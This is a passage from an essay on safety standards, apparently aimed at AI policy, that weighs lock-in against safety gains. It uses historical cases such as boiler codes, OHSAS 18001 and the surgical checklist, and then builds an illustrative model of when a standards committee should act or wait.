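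Some of the delay may have been useful. The regulator worried that the lamps would dazzle other drivers if the camera missed a car, and it used part of the time to develop a glare test on a track. But that test differed from the European one, so manufacturers could not just switch on the systems they already had, and few new American cars had adaptive beams in the first two years after the rule changed. More light on the road doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, and estimates of how many crashes the delay caused would be speculative.

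### Would these practices have lasted anyway?

A supporter of standards could reply that people keep using outdated practices even when no standard requires them. Doctors continue treatments that trials have discredited, and companies keep procedures because nobody remembers why they began. If a practice would have lasted ten years without a standard and lasts eleven with one, the standard has added only one year.

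| Practice | Evidence or request for change | Rule changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password expiry | 2010 study | 2017 as advice, 2025 as a prohibition | Card industry rules still required it in some cases |
| Tight blood-sugar control | March 2009 trial | By June 2009 | Little change in hospitals by the end of 2012 |
| Two fixed headlamp beams | 2013 petition | 2022 | Few cars with adaptive beams at first |

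The objection is right about blood sugar and partly right about passwords, because both practices continued where no current national rule required them. It is wrong about headlamps, where companies were ready to switch and the law stopped them. The difference seems to be mainly how binding the rule was. People who notice a mistake in advice can act on it even if most others don't, but under a binding rule they all have to wait for the revision.

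These cases are also weak evidence of how often standards cause lock-in. People remember them because something went wrong, and rarely notice when a committee picks a good practice and revises it on time.

A binding standard can also end a bad habit. NIST's 2025 prohibition applies even to agencies that ignored the 2017 advice or whose staff never read the 2010 study. Similarly, if American hospitals had been bound by a rule on blood sugar, the June 2009 correction might have changed their practice within months.

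But the same rule would have imposed tight control on every hospital from 2004. To illustrate with invented patient numbers, suppose 100,000 patients a year are suitable for the treatment, and NICE-SUGAR's figure of 26 extra deaths per 1,000 applies to all of them. A binding rule from 2004 to 2009 would have exposed 500,000 patients to the treatment and caused 13,000 extra deaths. If the guideline were only advice and a fifth of suitable patients received the treatment, it would cause 520 extra deaths a year. At that rate, the practice would have to continue out of habit for 25 years to cause as many deaths as five years of the binding rule.

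## How common standards improve safety, and the evidence that they do

When a practice works, requiring it can save more lives than recommending it. In the blood-sugar example, if tight control had prevented 26 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of causing them, a binding rule would have saved 13,000 people in five years, while advice that reached a fifth of patients would have saved 2,600. Common standards can also help indirectly, by changing what companies gain from cutting safeguards and what outsiders can check. The evidence on how much they help comes from steam boilers, workplaces and operating theatres, with very little from AI.

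### What companies and outsiders gain

A company can learn from a standard some of what others already know. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing for AI safety standards, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung point out that a standard describes companies' informal habits precisely enough for a newcomer to adopt them. The newcomer avoids much of the trial and error, and can hire people who learned to apply the same standard elsewhere.

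A company that knows how to make its product safer may still lose money by doing so. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape remarked in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that a pilot goes down with the plane, whereas in medicine the patient bears almost all the consequences of a mistake. AI developers are more like doctors than pilots, because much of the harm from their mistakes would fall on other people.

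An invented example shows how competition makes this worse. Developers A and B each have $12 million a year in sales, and testing their models properly costs each $2 million. If only one skips the tests, it releases its model earlier and takes $4 million of sales from the other. Each developer that skips the tests also creates a risk of an accident that would drive customers away from both companies. That risk costs each company $3 million on average, and the public much more. The table shows A's yearly earnings followed by B's, in millions of dollars.

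| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| A skips the tests | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

A earns $3 million more by skipping the tests, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both skip them and earn $6 million each, although they would earn $10 million each if both tested. A credible promise can help companies leave an inferior compatibility standard, but it doesn't help here, because A would gain by skipping even if it were certain that B would test.

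A binding standard changes the outcome if skipping the tests costs a developer more than $3 million in penalties on average. A penalty slightly above $3 million is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but it has to exceed $30 million if they catch only one in ten. The standard defines what counts as skipping the tests, but it works only if it is enforced with inspections and penalties. It also has to cover every serious competitor, since a developer it doesn't cover could still take customers from those that comply.

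Companies could agree among themselves to test, but competitors who coordinate may break antitrust law. American law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, and O’Keefe and colleagues think this makes it a less risky way for AI companies to work together on safety.

A common test lets customers and regulators compare results. Suppose two developers each have a model that gives dangerous instructions on 5% of attempts. The developer that asks once has a 5% chance of seeing this, but the one that asks 50 times has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, if the attempts are independent. Unless a standard fixes the number of attempts, the more careful developer is penalised because its model appears more dangerous.

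A published standard also gives auditors, courts and insurers something to check developers against. After an accident, a court can compare what the developer did with the standard, instead of choosing between two experts' opinions of what a careful developer would have done. An insurer can require compliance before it sells a policy, and it has a strong reason to check because it pays for accidents.

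Finally, companies that record incidents in the same way can pool them. Suppose a fault in a widely used safeguard causes an average of 0.3 serious incidents a year at each of ten developers. Seeing two or more incidents in a year might make a developer suspect a pattern, but one developer has only about a 4% chance of seeing that many, compared with about 80% for the ten together. They can add up their incidents only if they agree on what an incident is, which is difficult even for something as obvious as an exploding boiler. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880. An insurer's records list 170 for the same year, according to Scientific American's 1881 article *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

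### The American boiler code

The explosions in the insurer's records killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47. ASME estimates that about 100,000 boilers were in service in the United States by 1890, and that more than 2,000 had exploded in the previous ten years. On average, at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year.

Many owners made boilers more dangerous by raising the steam pressure to get more work out of them. The typical pressure for an engine rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. An owner who kept the pressure low was at a disadvantage against one who didn't, much like an AI developer that runs safety tests when its competitors don't.

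In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. A five-person board then drafted a short set of rules, including a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, and the Massachusetts legislature endorsed them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first national code in 1915, over the protests of some manufacturers who objected to limits on pressure. By the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code by law, according to ASME's *The History of ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*.

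| Period | Area and equipment | Explosions or incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | United States, steam boilers | 159 or 170 explosions | 259 |
| 1880s | United States, steam boilers | More than 2,000 explosions | No total given |
| About 1992 to 2001 | North America, boilers and pressure vessels | Not comparable | 127 in ten years |
| 2001 | North America, boilers and pressure vessels | 2,219 incidents of all kinds | 12 |

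The recent figures come from the National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, as reported in ACHR News, a trade magazine for the heating industry. Deaths fell 95%, from 259 in a single year to about 13 a year, while the American population grew more than fivefold. The later figure also covers more types of equipment and a larger area, so the like-for-like improvement was greater. The incidents in the last row include many much less serious than an explosion, so they can't be compared with the earlier counts.

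The fall in deaths is clear, but it doesn't show how much the code contributed. The first figure dates from 35 years before the code and the last from 86 years after. In between, factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, so a sawmill no longer needed a boiler to run its saws. Manufacturers had better steel and learned to weld it instead of riveting, and automatic controls took over from workers who might forget to check the water level. Any of these changes could have prevented explosions without a code.

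Inspection also improved alongside the code. C. O. Myers, an early leader of the National Board, called the Board "the enforcement body" of ASME's code committee and gave its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Better inspection is less of a rival explanation, because inspectors in different states could hardly have applied the same rules without a common code. But the figures reflect the combined effect of the code and its enforcement.

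ACHR News (2002) reported that human error played a part in 86% of the incidents in 2001. This would be expected if the code had eliminated most faults in design and construction but not operators' mistakes. However, better steel would have had the same effect. A fairer test would compare explosions in states that adopted the code early with those in states that adopted it late. The code probably accounts for much of the improvement in safety, especially because it stopped owners from competing on pressure, but we can't tell from these totals how much.

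### A certificate for workplace safety

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and later became the basis of ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it specified management processes and didn't set a target injury rate, so it wasn't obvious that certified factories would be safer.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) uses data that the boiler historians lacked. It combines records from some of the world's largest certifiers, covering 1995 to 2016, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury figures for individual workplaces.

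The study found a selection effect: workplaces seeking a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Customers can still use the certificate to choose a safer supplier. But someone who compared certified and uncertified workplaces to measure the standard's effect would attribute to the standard a difference that existed before certification.

To separate the two, the researchers first estimated from each workplace's characteristics how likely it was to become certified. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to become certified (propensity score matching), then compared how much injuries had changed in each group (difference-in-differences). Suppose injuries at a certified plant fall from 50 a year to 36, while those at a similar uncertified plant fall from 50 to 45. The certified plant would probably have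 reached 45 without certification, so the estimated effect is 9 fewer injuries a year, or 20% of 45.

The study's estimate was also 20%. Cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties fell by 24%. This is fairly strong evidence that a process standard can make workplaces safer as well as identify those that were already safer.

The method can't account for everything that changes at the time of certification. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace dangerous machinery, and the estimate of the standard's effect would wrongly include the effect of the new machinery. Employers also report the injuries themselves. A certified plant might record fewer injuries to protect its certificate, or more because it now keeps better records, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

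Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved after certification at 211 US-listed manufacturers. The benefits were greater where operations were complex and problems in one part of the business quickly affected others, which describes AI development fairly well. But sales growth, productivity and profits also improved. A safety certificate might produce these gains by attracting customers and reducing disruption, but they could also mean that companies tend to get certified when their management is improving in general.

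The 20% figure applies to workplaces that chose to be certified. A workplace that a government forces to comply might do only the minimum. The figure also covers injuries that are common enough to measure, and procedures that prevent falls and finger cuts won't necessarily prevent an explosion that destroys the plant. Similarly, an AI standard could reduce everyday errors without making a disaster less likely.

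### The surgical checklist

A trial of a checklist for operating theatres seemed to show that a standard could save lives almost for free. The surgical team stops at three points in an operation to go through a list of 19 items developed for the World Health Organization (WHO). Before the first cut, for example, they confirm who the patient is, which part of the body they are operating on, and that the patient has had any antibiotics needed. They also introduce themselves by name and role, so that a nurse who notices a mistake finds it easier to speak up.

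Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, as they reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. The British health service began a national checklist programme within weeks. According to *Checking in on the Checklist* (Buissonniere, 2019), almost 90% of operating theatres in the most developed countries had adopted the checklist ten years later, and at least 20 health ministries had made it a national standard.

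Ontario was among the places that moved quickly on surgical safety checklists, and from July 2010 its health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with those in the three months after, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

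| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How hospitals introduced the list | A leader at each site, training and a visit from the researchers | Published compliance figures, with no team training required |

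The Ontario study was large enough to detect a halving of deaths, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise. If the checklist caused the small drop in the table, it prevented about 64 deaths among the 106,370 patients, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

#### Did Ontario's hospitals really use the checklist?

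Hospitals in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes Leape's editorial on the Ontario study, in which he argued that the list probably "was not actually used". He wrote that if a hospital requires a checklist, someone will make sure that every box is ticked. The benefit comes from doing what the list describes and from making everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and a ministry can't bring this about by asking hospitals what percentage of operations used the list.

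Evidence from other places supports his view. After one Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. In the 2019 debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande point to Scotland, where hospitals introduced the checklist with careful support and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%. There was no similar change in deaths among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not in the others.

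Lack of support can't be the whole explanation for Ontario, because 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme or another special measure when they introduced the list. The hospitals that adopted it early, presumably the more enthusiastic ones, also did no better than those that waited. Three months may have been too short for staff to change how they worked together, but Haynes and colleagues had started measuring in the first week of use.

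#### Was the first result too good?

Urbach and colleagues suspected that the first study had exaggerated the benefit. In a reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they pointed out that earlier research had found that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. North American hospitals had also required many of the steps on the checklist for years, so reminding staff of them could hardly add much.

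The eight-hospital study compared patients before and after the change, with no control group. Staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but found that complications fell whether or not someone from the study was in the room. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

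The results from individual hospitals are also puzzling. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. At one hospital in a poorer country, timely antibiotics rose from 30% of patients to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The antibiotics are an obvious and plausible cause of that fall. But at one hospital in a rich country, staff were already carrying out all six steps for 94% of patients, and this share did not change, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain this, or staff might have taken more care because they were being observed.

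Selection could also explain some of the later successes. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of dying fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. But staff tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so the patients with complete lists were healthier to begin with. The South Carolina hospitals that finished a long voluntary programme were probably better run than those that dropped out, and deaths in the state as a whole did not fall. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams able to improve are the most likely to use the list well, but argue that such teams still need tools.

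In a randomised trial of the surgical checklist in two hospitals, complications fell, but the change in deaths was not statistically significant. Critics also objected that the analysis left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three reviews that combined the results of many checklist studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but he rated overall confidence in their results "critically low".

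Both explanations are probably partly right. The checklist seems to help where teams omit basic steps or hospitals invest in training, but it is unlikely to halve deaths in a modern hospital. Ontario's result matters most to a government considering a requirement, because the government can expect something similar if it asks for compliance figures without paying for training or sending observers. Supporters of a standard can blame weak implementation after any failure, even when the standard itself doesn't work. Checking that explanation requires someone to watch what people do, and Ontario relied on the hospitals' own reports.

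### Would AI standards change what the leading developers do?

While the EU AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues argued for AI standards based on how governments usually regulate technology. American lawmakers often refer to an existing standard instead of writing technical rules, and the EU asks for standards once it has a law. If nobody has put the best AI safety practices into a clear text by the time a law needs one, policymakers may overlook those practices.

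They also argue that standards bodies can update their texts faster than governments can change laws. The EU has since provided a partial counterexample. Its legislators took eight months to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, while the standards committee took 38 months to publish its first standard for those duties. But changing a date is much easier than writing a technical text.

If the existing committees prove unsuitable for advanced AI, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest investigating the creation of a new body that would revise its standards very quickly and state how much each one reduces the worst risks. Its standards would also forbid a company from concluding that a system is safe just because it has completed a checklist. That would address Ontario's problem in principle, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the company had thought more carefully about the system's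 safety.

A commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, supported the proposal but raised a serious difficulty. Standards are good at spreading practices from the leading companies to the rest, which raises the minimum level of safety. They rarely change what the leaders do, because the leaders developed the practices. If the most advanced models pose the greatest danger, a standard would have the least effect on the companies where it matters most. The commenter thought this obstacle could be overcome, but only by using standards in an unusual way.

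Another, more pessimistic commenter thought that a developer would have to go beyond any standard to make very advanced AI safe, and that the paperwork might slow down careful companies while a careless one ignored the standard and won the race. That could happen if the standard is voluntary or binds developers in only some countries. The risk is smaller if the standard covers all serious competitors and inspectors enforce it.

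The objection about leaders is strongest against the first benefit of standards, teaching companies what others already know. A committee can't teach the leading developer a test that nobody has invented. But in the example with two competing developers, both know how to test but skip it because testing loses them sales. A binding standard would change what both do, even if they wrote it themselves. It could also stop a leader from dropping a safeguard when a rival catches up. And one developer may have the best tests for biological risk while another has the best security, so a standard that combined the two would require something new of each.

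How much the objection matters also depends on where the danger comes from. If the risk is highest when the first developer builds a model with a new ability, raising the minimum for everyone else comes too late. But if ten developers reach the same dangerous ability within two years and the first has good safeguards, most of the risk comes from the other nine. A standard that brings them up to the first one's level would then be very valuable.

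The older cases offer some support both for and against the idea that standards mainly help those who are behind. In its favour, the surgical checklist was followed by a larger fall in deaths in hospitals in poorer countries, where staff had been omitting more of the basic steps. But OHSAS 18001 attracted workplaces that were already safer than similar ones, and their injuries still fell by about a fifth. A voluntary standard can therefore improve good performers while missing the worst, who don't apply. However, a leading AI developer might face a danger that nobody yet knows how to control, and none of those workplaces did.

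There appears to be no direct evidence that any AI standard has reduced harm. ISO/IEC 42001 is the most obvious one to study, but no public dataset shows which companies have adopted it, and the EU's first harmonised standard for AI has applied only since October 2026. To repeat the OHSAS study for AI, researchers would need companies' certification dates and several years of incident records, kept in the same way by certified and uncertified companies. Even then, they could measure only harms that happen fairly often. For a disaster that no developer has yet caused, the count would be zero in both groups. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as how often safeguards fail when testers attack them, and then judge whether fewer failures in testing mean a lower risk of disaster.

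## When to standardise: weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of error

A committee that isn't sure which safety practice works best can publish a standard now or wait until it knows more. If it waits, developers go longer without a standard that might have made their models safer. If it publishes now, it is more likely to choose a bad practice, which all developers must then follow until the committee corrects the standard.

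### A simple model of the choice

The model below compares these two losses. It is an original illustration with invented numbers. Dollar amounts are in millions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yearly safety benefit of a sound standard | 10 |
| C | Yearly cost of complying | 2 |
| H | Yearly harm from an unsound standard | 6 |
| L | Revision time in years | 5 |
| R | Cost of revising | 4 |
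| w | Years of waiting | 2 |
| p | Chance of choosing a sound practice now | 0.5 |
| q | Chance of choosing a sound practice after waiting | 0.8 |

An unsound standard can do harm as well as waste money, for example if customers trust a dangerous model because it passed a useless test.

Each year with a sound standard is worth B − C, so waiting w years costs (B − C)w. If the committee chooses an unsound practice, the public misses the benefit B for L years and suffers the harm H in each of them. Developers pay C either way. The committee then spends R on the revision, so the whole error costs (B + H)L + R. The chance of this error is 1 − p now and 1 − q later, so waiting lowers it by q − p. The committee should therefore act now if

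(B − C)w > (q − p)[(B + H)L + R]

Standardising now is better if the benefit lost by waiting is greater than the cost of an error multiplied by how much waiting would reduce its probability.

This calculation gives a benefit next year the same weight as one in ten years. It covers a period longer than w + L, so a committee that waits and then makes a mistake still has time to correct it. It also assumes that people notice an error at once and that the first revision fixes it.

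| Case | Cost of waiting | Average saving from waiting | Ten-year value of acting now | Ten-year value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 16 | 25.2 | 38 | 47.2 |
| Revision takes 1 year | 16 | 6 | 70 | 60 |
| p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 | 16 | 8.4 | 63.2 | 55.6 |

The committee should wait in the first case and act in the other two. If everything else stays as in the first case, waiting and acting are equally good when revision takes about 3.1 years. If revision takes one year, even a wait that guaranteed the right choice would save only 10, less than the 16 lost by waiting. A committee that gets faster at correcting its mistakes can therefore justify acting earlier, even if it knows no more about the practice.

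By the same formula, with a five-year revision time, each year of waiting is worth it only if it raises the chance of a sound choice by at least 8/84, or 9.5 percentage points. With a one-year revision time, it must raise the chance by 40 points. Researchers usually learn most at the start. If the chance rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 0.85 in the third, a committee with a five-year revision time should wait two years but not three.

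The formula compares acting now with acting later, but having no standard may be better than either. If complying costs more than the safety it brings is worth, the committee should wait, and it will reach the same answer each time it repeats the calculation. An immediate standard can also be better than a later one but worse than none. Suppose H is 20 and two years of waiting teach the committee nothing, so that p and q are both 0.5. Over eight years, acting now is worth −13 and waiting is worth −29, while having no standard is worth zero.

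### How quickly a standard goes out of date

A practice that is sound when the committee chooses it can become unsound as models outgrow it. Suppose it stays sound for m months, the committee freezes the text f months before publication, and a new edition appears every r months. If the practice was new when the committee froze the text, it has m − f months left at publication. The standard is then current for a share (m − f)/r of the time, bounded between 0 and 100%.

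| Practice stays sound (m) | Text frozen before publication (f) | Time between editions (r) | Share of time current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 60 months | 20% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 60 months | 30% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 0% |

Halving the freeze adds only ten percentage points if editions are five years apart. Publishing editions more often helps much more, unless the practice goes out of date before the standard appears, as in the last row. These freezes are realistic, since the EU's EN 18286 took nine months from enquiry draft to publication.

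With the earlier values of B, C and H, a standard that is current 20% of the time and harmful the rest of the time loses 4.8 million a year (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 − 2). It has to be current half the time to break even. If an outdated standard is useless but harmless, being current 20% of the time is just enough to cover the cost of complying.

AI models are improving quickly compared with these intervals. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, models can handle tasks nearly three times as long six months after the committee freezes its text, and about seven times as long after a year. A test designed for the older models might therefore be too easy by the time it becomes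 a standard. But some practices, such as requiring a company to name the person who approves a release, could last for decades.

### Publishing a standard in stages

Economists use the idea of a real option to study investments that a company can make in stages. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. The holder can profit from the whole of any rise in the share price but can lose only the price of the option, so the option is worth more when the share price is harder to predict.

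*The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (Gaynor and Bradner, 2001) recommends that a committee publish a simple standard when nobody knows what users will want, then decide at each stage whether to extend it. It also recommends dividing a standard into modules, so that the committee can replace a bad part and keep the good ones.

A committee can also publish part of a standard now and delay the rest, a choice the simple model leaves out. Suppose a standard has two equal parts, each with half the costs and benefits in the first table, and revision takes five years. The committee is fairly sure about the first part (p = 0.8, q = 0.9) but less sure about the second (p = 0.5, q = 0.8). Waiting two years costs 8 for each part, but saves 4.2 on the first and 12.6 on the second. The committee should therefore publish the first part now and delay the second, provided developers can use the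 first part by itself. This is worth 4.6 more than publishing both now and 3.8 more than delaying both.

Dividing a standard into modules takes extra work, because the committee has to make sure the modules work together and retest them when one changes. Gaynor and Bradner cite a result from computer design that a system with j modules is worth √j times as much as the same system built in one piece. Four modules would double the system's value, but this calculation doesn't include the extra work.

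Gaynor and Bradner's main evidence comes from the internet. Its first email specification was four pages long, and attachments came only later, in over 100 pages of further specifications. The rival X.400 standard started with many more features and was far less successful. This supports starting small, but the internet's standards may have won for other reasons too. They acknowledge that some internet protocols failed and that at least one from the rival family succeeded.

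They limit their advice to fast-changing technologies that customers would pay for even without a standard. Customers can then choose between competing versions. People soon find out whether an email program delivers their messages, but an AI developer's customers rarely learn that its test for biological risk missed something. Someone else therefore has to compare safety practices, and governments or researchers may have to pay for that work.

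A company can't fully recover what it spends on adopting a standard, so it has a reason to wait until it is more confident that the standard will succeed (Delaney and Driouchi, 2024, *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*). Delaney and Driouchi give a formula for when a company should follow another's standard. If its returns grow by 1% a year on average, with a yearly volatility of 20%, and it discounts them at 5%, it should wait until the expected returns are worth about 2.2 times the cost of adoption. At 40% volatility, it should wait until they are worth about 3.9 times the cost. The formula counts only the company's own returns, not the harm to other people while it waits. A company may therefore have good financial reasons to delay adopting a safety standard long after the public would benefit from it.

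### What a committee can learn by waiting

The chance of choosing well rises from p to q only if someone tries the candidate practices and shares the results. If the committee waits two years while every developer keeps its results secret, it loses the benefit of a standard for that time and learns almost nothing.

*Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) models technologies that people can judge only by using them. Two users can adopt the same technology at once, or each can try a different one and decide later whether to converge. Trying both reveals which is better, but the users lose the benefits of compatibility in the meantime. Each also becomes invested in its own technology and has to pay to switch.

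In an invented example, each technology is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 per period, independently of the other, and switching costs 5.5. Choi's formula then implies that experimenting is better if compatibility is worth less than 0.75 per period to each user. The threshold falls to 0.45 if users care half as much about the second period as the first, because the losses from experimenting come first and the benefits come later.

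This favours experimenting more for safety practices than for rail gauges, because developers lose less by using different tests than railways do by using different gauges. But Choi assumes that each user sees the results of the other's trial, and competing AI developers might not share theirs. He also notes that nobody may want to try a risky technology that looks unpromising, even if it could prove extremely valuable and the group would gain from a trial. A developer might similarly hesitate to be the only one to spend a year on an unusual safety test.

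#### Some learning needs a standard first

Researchers can't easily compare safeguards until developers measure safety in the same way. In *The Economics of Standardization*, a report for the UK government, Swann (2010) explains that measurement standards can help innovators show that a new product is better. He cites a study that found British industries' use of the national measurement system had a positive effect on product innovation. A committee could therefore learn more while it waits to choose a safeguard if it agrees early on how to measure safety.

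Agreeing early on the safeguard itself could have the opposite effect. Cabral and Salant (2007) argue in *Evolving Technologies and Standardization* that early standardisation weakens companies' incentives to invest in research, because each can benefit from the others' work without paying for it. In the simple model, this could lengthen the revision time, since the committee can't replace a bad practice until somebody develops a better one.

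#### Companies become attached to their own practices

While a committee waits, developers become more tied to their existing practices. In Choi's model, a user deciding whether to switch ignores the benefit to the other user. The users therefore converge less often than would be best for them as a group. Because they foresee this, they sometimes agree on a standard too early.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect norms against false statements by AI systems to form "deliberately or organically", and think the core of the first standards could last for decades. If so, waiting lets other people set the standard, perhaps in reaction to a scandal. But Evans and colleagues worry that a badly chosen rule could become a fixed official view of what is true, so their argument supports careful early work more clearly than an early binding standard.

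Entrenchment adds to the cost of waiting. In the first case above, waiting is better than acting now by $9.2 million. If two years of separate development would raise the cost of bringing developers together by more than that, the committee should act now. For ten developers, that is less than $1 million each, so entrenchment could easily change the decision in a close case.

### What research on innovation shows about timing

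There is little direct evidence on when to standardise. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* notes that earlier writers had described the harm from standardising too early or too late, but that nobody had systematically studied how timing affects innovation.

Comparing past successes and failures can make early standardisation look better than it was, because people see the losses from experimenting but not any better technology that an early standard ruled out. One writer whom Choi discusses favoured early standardisation after comparing two kinds of computer network, one for which the industry planned a common standard from the start and one for which companies first sold incompatible versions. Choi replies that if everyone adopts one technology, nobody learns how good the others would have been.

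Comparing countries avoids part of this problem. The economists Cabral and Kretschmer describe how the European Commission focused on standardising high-definition television and mobile telephony early, while American policy was very different. But Europe and the United States also differed in their companies and markets, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of timing.

Swann reviews surveys that asked British companies whether standards gave them useful information and whether regulations constrained their innovation. An early analysis suggested that both very old and very new standards held companies back. Old standards could tie companies to outdated technology, and new ones could require difficult changes. A later, more thorough analysis found that the result depended on the statistical model, so it isn't clear that standards have a best age. The question about constraints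 also covered regulations, so the answers are weak evidence about voluntary standards.

*The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) used a German innovation survey to study what companies gained from their innovation efforts.

| | Formal standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low market uncertainty | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
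| High market uncertainty | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

The finding on standards seems to contradict the advice to wait when uncertainty is high. The two may be compatible, because companies can abandon a voluntary standard sooner than a regulation. A voluntary standard would then have a short revision time in practice, and in the simple model, acting early is better when revision is quick. This is an interpretation, since Blind and colleagues base their own argument on unequal information and on companies' influence over regulators. The explanation also wouldn't apply to a standard that a law or a customer's contract requires companies to follow.

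The study is a reason to doubt that committees should always wait for a technology to settle before standardising, but it doesn't show that early standards make AI safer. It measured innovation, and uncertainty about a market is different from uncertainty about whether a safety test works.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Real-options arguments usually favour waiting because a company can't recover its investment. With a safety standard, the public could also suffer irreversible harm, either from waiting or from standardising too soon.

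Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, and a sound standard lowers its yearly chance from 2% to 1%. The average benefit is $10 million a year, which is the value of B in the first table. Now suppose an unsound standard raises the chance from 2% to 2.6% because developers trust a bad test and drop other safeguards. The average harm is $6 million a year, which is the value of H.

Whether a bad standard makes people less careful matters more here than how bad the disaster would be. If the disaster cost $10 billion, B and H would both be ten times as large. With a five-year revision time, waiting two years would then cost 196 and save 241, so the committee should still wait. If an unsound standard were useless but harmless, waiting would save only 151, and the committee should act at once.

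Money is a poor measure of a disaster from which society couldn't recover, because later savings can't make up for it. The committee could instead compare the options by their probability of disaster. The table gives the sum of the yearly probabilities over the first seven years, which is a good approximation of the overall probability when the yearly ones are small.

| Revision time | Act now | Wait two years |
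|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| 1 year | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Standardising now is clearly safer than waiting if the standard can be revised quickly. When revision is slow, the two choices are almost equally dangerous, and a small change in the assumptions could change which is safer.

These figures still hold only if people notice a bad standard immediately. A useless test for a rare disaster could look successful for years because no disaster had happened. If researchers took two years to find the flaw and the committee took one more to correct it, the bad standard would stay in use for three years, even though the committee was fast.

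## Ways to standardise that make mistakes cheaper to correct

In the timing model, a committee that can revise a standard within a year can justify publishing it earlier than a committee that needs five years. A committee can partly control how long revision takes by choosing what the standard fixes, who writes the details and how long those details stay in force. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models combines several of these choices, so its first year offers some evidence on how they work.

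### Leave the method open

A process standard lets a developer replace a useless test without waiting for a committee. It could still require the developer to record why it chose each test and have someone outside the development team check those reasons.

Leaving the method open makes requirements vague. The EU code requires developers of the most advanced models to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to promote a "healthy risk culture". Developers could reasonably disagree about what this involves. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret this one commitment. The study includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. If auditors start working from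 the checklist, developers will probably treat it as compulsory, and the method will no longer be open. But the EU can replace a checklist in a study much faster than one in a standard.

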